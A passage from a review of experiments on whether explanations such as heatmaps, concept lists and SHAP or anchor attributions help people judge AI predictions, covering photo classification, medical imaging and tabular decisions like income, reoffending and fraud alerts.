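These experiments are fairly typical of the literature. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps had some benefit in 55.3 per cent of those 47 studies, some negative effect in 29.8 per cent and, in at least some comparisons, no detectable effect in 70.2 per cent.

The shares add up to 155 per cent because a study counts once for each kind of result it reports. Of the 47 studies, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a harm and 33 a null effect, which makes 73 entries. In Shen and Huang's second experiment, for example, heatmaps made workers less accurate for two kinds of classifier error and had no significant effect for the other three, so the experiment found both harms and null effects.

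The 55.3 per cent is therefore not the chance that a heatmap will help, because a study counts as showing a benefit whether heatmaps helped in every condition or in only one of six. The counts also ignore effect sizes and sample sizes. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance, so some of the recorded benefits and drawbacks may be due to chance.

Müller separated questions about the AI, such as "Which label will the classifier give this photograph?", from questions about the image, such as "Is this bird a lorikeet?" Heatmaps helped more often with questions about the AI, where the benefits appeared mostly when the AI was wrong. With questions about the image, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right.

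A heatmap can show that a classifier has used an odd part of the image, which helps people predict its mistakes. Some studies in the review suggest that this matters most for pictures that people find easy, because they would otherwise assume that the classifier will get them right. When people have to classify the image themselves, a heatmap for a right answer may direct them to the feature that distinguishes the correct class, while a heatmap for a wrong answer directs them to whatever misled the classifier.

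The experiments described above partly fit this pattern. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants about the AI, and heatmaps seem to have helped mainly when the AI was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to judge what was in the picture, and Grad-CAM helped mainly when the AI's label was right. Shen and Huang's results do not fit, since they asked about the AI and used only images it had misclassified, yet found that heatmaps did harm. Müller suggests that heatmaps are better at exposing errors caused by irrelevant parts of a picture than errors between classes that look alike. This explanation covers most of Shen and Huang's photographs, but not those in which the classifier relied on the background.

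Heatmaps have a poor record of helping people make decisions about images, whether the images are easy or difficult. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces and did no better with heatmaps. They presumably knew that wrinkles mattered, but no one can tell from a highlighted wrinkle whether a face is 45 or 55 years old. Deliberately faulty heatmaps also made little difference. In another study, heatmaps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of the desired effect.

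Müller concludes that the few benefits of heatmaps in ordinary classification tasks came from weak comparisons or particular conditions. *HIVE*, for example, compared its participants only with random guessing. When studies compared heatmaps with other explanations, such as similar photographs, the heatmaps usually did worse, as they did in Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet test.

### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

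The classifiers in these studies are old by 2026 standards, and newer vision models can do much more than assign one of a fixed set of labels. Recent tests of heatmaps for the newer models have often not measured people's decisions.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) introduced heatmaps for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. Participants saw a picture with two captions and judged which one CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6 per cent of the time without heatmaps and 80.0 per cent with them. This is a larger gain than Alqaraawi and colleagues found, perhaps because participants saw a heatmap for each caption. But the evidence is weak. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, which assumes that heatmaps could only help. A two-sided test would give about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If participants did the set without heatmaps first,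 practice may also have contributed to the gain.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did test decisions, but with abstract puzzles instead of photographs. Each puzzle is a set of panels containing shapes, and the solver works out the missing panel from the pattern. In a first study, 27 people answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap made by covering parts of the puzzle or a text written by a language model. Participants could change their answer at each stage.

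| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation increased only their confidence. These figures combine the two kinds of explanation, so they do not show the effect of the heatmaps alone.

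In a second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI and solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a heatmap, a text explanation or the AI's probability for each option. These groups solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among them. The AI was right on 60 per cent of the puzzles, so someone who accepted every answer would have done about as well as the best group.

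With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the heatmaps. The comparison also didn't fully isolate that effect, because the heatmap group saw the answers of a neural network called DCNet, while half the answers shown to the prediction-only group came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model.

Other researchers have tried showing users what a model detected in a picture instead of which parts of the picture influenced its label. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied models that first detect named features and then calculate the label from them. In one experiment, 342 people sorted photographs of two species of sparrow, and the AI labelled eight of every ten birds correctly. One group worked without the AI, and another saw only its label. A third group also saw a list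 of six features, such as "striped chest", with the detected ones in blue and the others in grey. A fourth could switch features on or off and see whether the label changed.

Such a list lets a user check which features the model detected. If the model has missed a striped chest, the user can see the stripes on the bird and correct the model. A heatmap with a red patch on the chest would show only that the chest affected the prediction.

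Even so, the lists helped only in some circumstances. In a parallel experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its list of features were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its label, but across all the emails the two groups did not differ significantly (83 and 81 per cent). From the two experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help people more than the label alone when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the features, and use the switches.

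## Heatmaps in expert image reading

Heatmaps seem better suited to medical images than to photographs of birds and dogs. Radiologists know what disease looks like, so they can judge whether a highlighted spot is a tumour or a harmless blood vessel. Signs of disease may also be small and faint, so a heatmap can help just by showing where to look. But a highlighted spot on a healthy scan can suggest disease that is not there.

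### Diabetic eye disease

Sayres, Taly and colleagues found both effects in a study of diabetic retinopathy, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019). Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, which doctors grade from photographs on a five-step scale. Ten ophthalmologists (five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina specialist in training) graded 1,796 photographs without AI, with a neural network's scores for the five grades, or with the scores and a heatmap made by integrated gradients.

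The table shows how well the doctors detected moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of eyes with such disease that they identified, and specificity is the share of other eyes that they correctly cleared.

| What the doctors saw | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Photograph and AI's scores | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Photograph, scores and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

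The AI's scores account for 8.1 points of the gain in sensitivity and the heatmap for 1.2. On the full five-step scale, doctors who saw both the scores and the heatmap graded diseased eyes more accurately than they did unaided, but graded healthy eyes less accurately because they overdiagnosed them. The specificity figures leave out some of these errors, because a doctor who graded a healthy eye as mildly diseased was still right that the disease was not moderate or worse.

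Normalising the heatmaps may explain the overdiagnosis, since it gives even a faint map a vivid patch of colour. In a healthy eye, that patch may fall on an ordinary blood vessel, and a doctor looking for damage may mistakenly see it there.

With the AI's help, the retina specialists were more accurate than either they or the network were alone, which few human-AI teams achieve. But Sayres and colleagues found that for most photographs, the scores and heatmap together worked only as well as the scores alone. The specialists' success is therefore stronger evidence for combining their judgment with the AI's predictions than for using heatmaps.

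### Clinicians and a biased model

A doctor's knowledge should help most when a heatmap shows why a model went wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately created models that fail in this way. They recruited 457 US clinicians who treat hospital patients, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

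Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a biased one. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heatmaps with all the predictions. For a biased prediction, the heatmap highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could notice the fault.

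Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| Model | Change with prediction only | Change with prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did little to expose the bias. With them, clinicians recovered about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy they lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

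These clinicians treat pneumonia regularly, so they presumably knew where on an X-ray to look for it. They may not have known that a heatmap highlighting the wrong area was a reason to reject the prediction. It is also hard to work out from only three cases that a model responds to age.

### Right and wrong advice on chest X-rays

Some systems mark the relevant part of an X-ray with an arrow or a box instead of a heatmap. These marks are less ambiguous than a colour scale and cover less of the image. But in the two main experiments on them, radiologists drew the marks, probably placing them better than an attribution method would. The findings about how doctors respond to these well-drawn marks may therefore not fully apply to Grad-CAM.

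In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight patients and received a suggested diagnosis for each, which was always correct. For half the patients, arrows pointed to the area of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

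Arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. They were already right on most of the X-rays, so they had less room to improve, but on the hardest one the arrows seemed to help them considerably. The non-radiologists also rated advice with arrows 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, but arrows made hardly any difference to either group's confidence in their diagnoses.

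Because the advice was always right, any doctor who agreed with it was scored as accurate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the arrows helped doctors see a collapsed lung they would otherwise have missed or simply made them more likely to agree. The arrows also seem to have improved accuracy less when the advice was labelled as AI. Gaube and colleagues' statistical model implies that arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.3 for advice labelled as human and by about 1.3 for advice labelled as AI, although this difference could be due to chance.

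The distinction between seeing and agreeing matters because doctors find it hard to reject wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment with the same patients but no arrows, doctors at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate suggestions, and those with less expertise tended to agree more.

#### Boxes and example X-rays

A 2024 experiment in the journal *Radiology* included 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes on the X-ray marking the regions behind the diagnosis, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

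| AI's advice | Right diagnoses with boxes | Right diagnoses with example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, doctors who saw boxes did significantly better than those who saw example X-rays. When it was wrong, both groups did very badly and did not differ significantly, although the experiment included too little wrong advice to detect a modest effect. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the boxes may have helped, or the example X-rays may have put doctors off correct advice, perhaps because the patient's X-ray looked different from the typical one.

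Doctors also decided faster with boxes, taking about 19 seconds instead of 23 when the advice was correct. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they called simple trust, which is high when someone quickly agrees with the advice. Boxes increased it for both correct and wrong advice. Across all the X-rays, doctors with boxes gave the right diagnosis 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 75.3 per cent they would have scored by accepting every piece of advice.

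When the AI wrongly diagnosed pneumonia on the one normal X-ray, 11 of the 28 doctors shown an example X-ray correctly called it normal, compared with 6 of the 28 shown boxes. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are consistent with the overdiagnosis of healthy eyes that Sayres and colleagues found.

The AI also displayed a confidence score for each diagnosis. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the score was low, and the other doctors only if it was high. The researchers suggest that less expert doctors are easily swayed when the score is high and the AI marks a spot, while radiologists are especially sceptical when the score is low and the AI offers only a comparison. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because the researchers also drew the boxes more precisely when the score was high.

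Judging by their ratings, radiologists were better than the other doctors at recognising bad advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.39 points more useful.

### Brain scans and ignored advice

Two studies of brain scans showed doctors an AI's predictions both with and without marks on the image. In the smaller one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the heatmap, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review that rates this experiment among the few with a low risk of bias. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant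 and amounts to one extra correct scan for every five neurosurgeons. The fixed order should, if anything, have favoured the heatmap, because the neurosurgeons had already considered each scan twice before the heatmap was added.

The larger study, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), found more benefit. Its 125 participants, a mix of radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. They each read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice. They also improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

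The Lancet Digital Health has since published the study. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results and reports that 50 radiologists and 75 less expert readers took part. The AI was right on 80 per cent of the scans. When it was right and showed annotations, it multiplied people's odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. If readers were right on 80 per cent of scans unaided, for example, this would raise their accuracy to 88 per cent.

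That figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the prediction itself. It also excludes the scans that the AI got wrong. Yesil reports a comparison of annotated and plain predictions for usefulness, which readers rated only 0.12 points higher with annotations. Less expert readers were more enthusiastic. Annotations did not significantly shorten reading times, perhaps because readers spent the time checking the marked areas.

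In this study, rejecting correct advice lowered people's performance more than accepting wrong advice did. This partly reflects how often the AI was right. Suppose a doctor reads 50 scans, rejects 15 per cent of the 40 correct predictions and accepts half of the 10 wrong ones. Underreliance then causes six errors and overreliance five, even though the doctor handles wrong predictions much worse. With a less accurate AI, overreliance would cause a larger share of the errors.

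*Calibrating Reliance* provides similar evidence from simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, who interpreted knee scans, heart traces and other tests before seeing the AI's advice. Ignoring the advice was more common and more harmful than following it too readily, and the advice raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. If doctors mostly err by ignoring a good AI, a display that makes them agree with it more often will improve their diagnoses, whether or not it helps them tell good advice from bad. This may explain why annotations helped with brain scans. Senoner and colleagues (2024) also found that heatmaps helped both radiologists and factory workers.

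### Named features in skin cancer diagnosis

To detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, dermatologists examine moles for particular signs, such as an irregular network of pigment. A heatmap alone does not identify these signs. It might colour the edge of a mole without showing whether the classifier responded to the pigment there, the shape of the border or a stray hair. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a classifier that labels the sign it detects and outlines the area where the sign appears.

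The classifier learned the signs from images on which dermatologists had marked them, so its explanations use dermatologists' own terms. A doctor can look inside the outline, judge whether the pigment network is irregular, and reject the diagnosis if it is not.

In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin, half of them melanomas and half ordinary moles. They first did so with the AI's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the AI's explanation as well, not knowing they had seen the images before. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent.

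The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but it amounted to less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The experiment had two parts, one with 51 dermatologists whose webcams tracked their eye movements and one with 25 who wore a more precise eye tracker. The gain was 3.2 points in the webcam part and 2.3 points in the other, where it was not significant.

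The dermatologists always saw the explanations second, after they had already practised on the same 16 images. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that radiologists have a poor memory for images they have read, and think the same is likely true of dermatologists. Practice at the task could still have helped. An experiment in which half the dermatologists saw the explanations first would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

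Some of the gain may also have come from dermatologists following the AI more often. In the 753 diagnoses with eye-tracking data, they agreed with the AI 85.5 per cent of the time without explanations and 87.4 per cent of the time with them. The AI's balanced accuracy on test images was 86.5 per cent, higher than the dermatologists' even with explanations, so agreeing with it more often would probably have raised their scores.

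The eye trackers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. With the plain AI, dermatologists made 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the diagnosis and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement evidently led them to look harder in both conditions. The explanations did not reduce this effort, and they added more to look at. An eye tracker can't show whether a doctor who looked at an outlined area was checking the AI's reasoning or just noticing the outline.

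#### Experience and the value of explanations

More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, which suggests that they knew where to look. Experience had almost no correlation with how much the explanations helped (−0.08). In an earlier experiment by Chanda and others, more experienced dermatologists benefited more. But that experiment measured experience by how regularly they used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, while the 2025 experiment counted years in the profession.

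The earlier experiment also found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Its system showed every sign the classifier detected, including doubtful ones, whereas the newer system showed only the one it was most confident about. Chanda and colleagues think the longer lists may have confused people. If so, choosing which signs to leave out may matter as much as naming the rest. The 2025 experiment did not test either version against a bare heatmap, so it does not show that named signs work better than colours.

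All these participants were trained to recognise skin cancer, unlike most patients who consult an AI about a mole. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), quotes dermatology researcher Roxana Daneshjou on this difference. Daneshjou and fellow researchers found that people with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled when an explainable model was wrong.

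### A heatmap before the diagnosis

Most experiments present a heatmap together with the AI's answer, but Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed the heatmap first in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-ray images and in some hospitals also interpret them. Each participant viewed three examinations of an arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21, and decided whether each image showed a fracture or other abnormality. They answered again after seeing a heatmap, and once more after learning the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

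The AI was an image network that had done well on its original test images and badly on these, where it was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Rainey and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to a system that performs worse in a hospital than in the laboratory. Participants were right this often at each stage:

| Participants and examinations | Unaided | After heatmap | After AI's diagnosis |
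|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all examinations | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Students, abnormality present | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, all examinations | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| Qualified, abnormality present | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap made no difference to the qualified radiographers overall and seems to have made the students less accurate. When an abnormality was present, the heatmap significantly reduced the accuracy of the two groups combined, and the students' accuracy fell by almost 13 points. The network produced a heatmap whether or not it had detected an abnormality, so participants had to guess what the colours meant. A student who had correctly spotted a fracture may have changed their mind when the colour appeared somewhere else.

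Accuracy rose after the AI's diagnosis, but the rise may not be entirely due to the AI. In the first two stages, participants judged one image at a time. By the last stage they had seen all the images in the examination, and a fracture that is invisible from the front may be obvious from the side.

Students reported changing their answers more often than qualified radiographers did, after 23.5 per cent of the heatmaps compared with 14.3 per cent, and after 32.7 per cent of the AI's diagnoses compared with 19.3 per cent. When the AI was right, students' accuracy rose by 13 points from the first stage to the last. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for the qualified radiographers. Both groups gained about the same amount from correct diagnoses, so the main advantage of experience was in resisting wrong ones.

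Unaided, participants did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so people and the AI tended to fail on different images. A good explanation should be most valuable in this situation. Someone who could tell whose judgment to trust on each image would have done much better than either, but the heatmaps did not give participants that ability.

Forty-three per cent of the participants read the X-rays on a mobile phone, which may explain why even the qualified radiographers were right only a little more than half the time. Each participant read three examinations, so the results for any one type of case rest on few decisions. The qualified group's higher accuracy was not statistically significant.

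### When the heatmap is the prediction

Some 2026 medical studies evaluate software that includes heatmaps without measuring what the heatmaps contribute. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program on chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs, a position that makes pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) hard to see. Three residents (doctors in specialist training) and three intensive care specialists read each X-ray unaided, then immediately read it again with the program's heatmap.

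| Reader | Sensitivity without and with heatmap | Specificity without and with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 46.8% → 57.3% | 96.7% → 96.2% |
| Specialists | 65.6% → 68.0% | 90.9% → 95.6% |
| Program alone | 61.0% | 94.3% |

Residents found significantly more cases, and specialists raised significantly fewer false alarms. The changes in residents' false alarms and in the cases specialists found were not significant. Residents improved most on the large air pockets that may need draining, where their sensitivity rose from 71.4 to 88.9 per cent. Specialists had already found 94.4 per cent of these on their own.

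These results don't show that heatmaps themselves help inexperienced doctors find disease. This program draws a heatmap only when it detects something, so the heatmap also reveals the program's prediction. The words "abnormality in the right lung" might have worked equally well. The heatmap is very unlikely to be what helped the specialists, because they improved on lungs without a pneumothorax. For most of these the program displayed nothing, from which the specialists could tell that it had found nothing. The second reading may also have contributed, because doctors sometimes notice on a second look what they missed on the first.

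The program also detects nodules and areas of dense lung, but its heatmap does not show which kind of abnormality it has found. On one X-ray, it highlighted a region that contained both dense tissue and a large air pocket. Nakamura and colleagues counted this as a missed pneumothorax because the heatmap did not single out the air. A doctor who diagnosed only the dense tissue could have taken the heatmap as confirmation.

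Other studies report the accuracy of the model rather than that of radiologists using it. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30,020 CT images from 790 patients. The classifiers sorted test images into cancer and non-cancer with 99 per cent accuracy. The system also provides explanations for radiologists, and they report that using radiologists' feedback on these explanations improved its results.

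## SHAP and LIME attributions in decisions about tabular cases

In experiments, bar charts of SHAP scores have rarely improved people's decisions about loans, payments or defendants beyond what they achieved with the prediction alone, even though these charts avoid some of the ambiguities of a heatmap.

### Charts and confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a chart of Shapley values helps people tell reliable predictions from doubtful ones. Crowd workers saw eight attributes of a person, such as age and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attributes came from the census data used in Kaur and colleagues' studies. Because the workers lacked expertise, the researchers also showed them the share of people with each attribute value who earned that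 much (5 in 10 for managers, for example).

After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They first gave their own answer, then saw the model's, and if the two differed, chose which to submit. A right answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each level of the model's confidence, so that the set contained many low-confidence predictions. The model was right on 75 per cent of these cases, and participants on their own were right on about 65 per cent.

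In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the model's confidence in each prediction. They switched to the model's answer considerably more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, while the other participants switched about equally often at every level of confidence. In the second experiment, nine people saw a Shapley chart instead of the confidence score and behaved like those who had seen neither.

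The chart contained a clue to the model's confidence. Orange bars represented features that pointed to a high income and blue bars those that pointed to a low one, so the model's confidence was highest when one colour far outweighed the other. But a reader had to add up nine bars to see this. Zhang and colleagues had thought that readers might recognise a doubtful prediction because no feature stood out. But a prediction can also be doubtful because two strong features point in opposite directions, and a chart with two long bars does not make the prediction look uncertain.

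Neither the confidence scores nor the charts made people's final answers significantly more accurate. With only nine people in the chart group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The result for confidence scores is based on more people. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, even when the model was close to guessing, so those who rightly distrusted a doubtful prediction had no better answer of their own. The same problem probably applies to charts.

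### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* reports an experiment with 300 crowd workers. Half judged people's incomes from census data, and the other half judged whether US criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant decided 50 cases without AI, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and explanations.

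The explanations were anchors, if-then rules stating which facts about a case were enough to determine the model's prediction. An anchor for a defendant might be "if aged over 50 with no earlier offences, then will not reoffend". Anchors pick out important features but don't score them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME.

The predictions improved people's judgments of income, on which the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. They made no significant difference to judgments of defendants, on which the AI was right only 69 per cent of the time and people without it already scored 64 per cent. Adding anchors did not significantly improve judgments on either task. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but anchors did not make them better at this. Of the 200 people who had the AI's help, 14 were more accurate than the predictions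 they had seen, including ten who saw predictions alone and four who also saw anchors.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked whether the benefit depends on how much people know about the task. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In another, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

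Wang and Yin tested whether explanations help people understand a model, recognise uncertain predictions and trust the model only as much as they should. Participants made 32 decisions, answering each time before and after seeing the model's prediction. A control group saw no explanation. Each of the other groups saw one of two kinds of feature score, similar past cases, or counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the prediction.

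Many of the explanations brought none of these benefits on the unfamiliar task. On the familiar task, feature contributions, the kind of score that SHAP calculates, brought more of them than the other explanations did. This fits the argument of Chen and colleagues that people need their own intuitions to see where a model goes wrong, because few people know how much elevation should count towards a prediction of spruce.

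The two tasks also used different data and models, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference. A familiar task is evidently not enough on its own, since people in the anchor experiment also judged defendants and gained nothing from the explanations.

### Visible weights and unusual apartments

More information about a model can also make people less likely to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. The workers had help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

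Some participants saw these weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the prediction. Within each group, the model used two features for some participants and eight for others. The weights are the same for every apartment, so they are not quite attributions. But multiplying them by an apartment's features gives the amount each feature adds to its predicted price, so the display offered much the same information as an attribution.

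The researchers included apartments for which the model's predictions were far too high. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, although a buyer is unlikely to value them that much in a home for one or two people. People who saw the model's weights could easily have worked out this flaw, yet in the first experiment they corrected the inflated prediction less than people who did not see the weights.

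| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect of visible weights on the correction of large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate the price | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices a tenth as high | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate every price before seeing the model, then revise | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | See the prediction, then estimate the price; half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

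Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm from seeing the weights. The first is that a high number may have influenced people's own estimates, since those who knew the weights could predict the model's output well and, in the first two experiments, had just written down a price that was much too high. This cannot be the whole reason, because the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step. The second is that the weights took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. The warning, a line of red text pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, supports this explanation because it removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The third experiment may have worked in a similar way, since people had to look at each apartment before the model could distract them.

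For ordinary apartments, seeing the weights of the two-feature model made people better at forward simulation but did not make them follow the model's predictions more closely. Following them more closely would have improved people's price estimates, because the model's were more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the least accurate estimates of any group given a model.

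A warning that a case is unusual is simpler than an explanation of the prediction. Software can often produce this warning by comparing the case with the training data, but this method would miss errors on cases that look normal.

### Checking alerts

Banks and hospitals often use classifiers to raise alerts, and a person then decides which alerts are genuine. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied this kind of decision. Its 159 participants were mainly students with some knowledge of machine learning, and they did simplified tasks.

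In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000. They saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence score. For each of ten people, they answered first without SHAP scores and then again with them. They were right 59 per cent of the time without SHAP scores and 61 per cent with them.

The difference was not significant, but a non-significant result can mean that a study was too small. Weerts and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in either direction, the limit they had set for a difference large enough to matter. The design should have favoured SHAP, because participants saw the scores on their second look at each case. In a separate set of cases, SHAP scores did not noticeably change how much mental effort people reported.

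The students' written reflections showed that they did use the scores. They took a score that made sense to them as evidence that the prediction was right, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence when a score did not make sense. One group noticed that a person's investment gains had lowered the predicted chance of a high income, which seemed backwards, and concluded that the true chance was higher than the model's. Attributions are meant to encourage this kind of reasoning, but it did not lead to more right answers overall.

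The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and 13 features. They judged predictions about whether Portuguese secondary-school pupils would pass mathematics. Each participant saw SHAP scores for one set of pupils and not for another, and explained every answer. Again, the scores made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did change what people wrote about:

| Pupil and feature | SHAP score | Mentioned without SHAP | Mentioned with SHAP |
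|---|---|---|---|
| First pupil, number of absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 answers | 11 of 29 answers |
| Second pupil, earlier failures | 0.05 | 5 of 20 answers | 11 of 25 answers |
| Third pupil, plans for higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 answers | 8 of 27 answers |

Large attribution scores drew people's attention to facts they would otherwise have ignored. This can help if they have overlooked something important, but it can also lead them to count the same evidence twice. For example, a participant might lower their estimate of a pupil's chances because of absences that the model's prediction already reflects.

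### Professionals and real cases

Students may lack the knowledge to use an attribution well, so experiments with professionals are particularly valuable. In a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen in the blood. They did better with a system that displayed predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. The experiment measured how well the doctors judged the risk, not just whether they accepted the advice. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) that no condition showed the predictions without explanations, so the whole improvement might have come from the predictions.

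*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included the missing condition. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer in their usual software. The retailer's model scores each payment for risk. The system automatically approves low-risk payments, rejects high-risk ones, and leaves the rest to the analysts.

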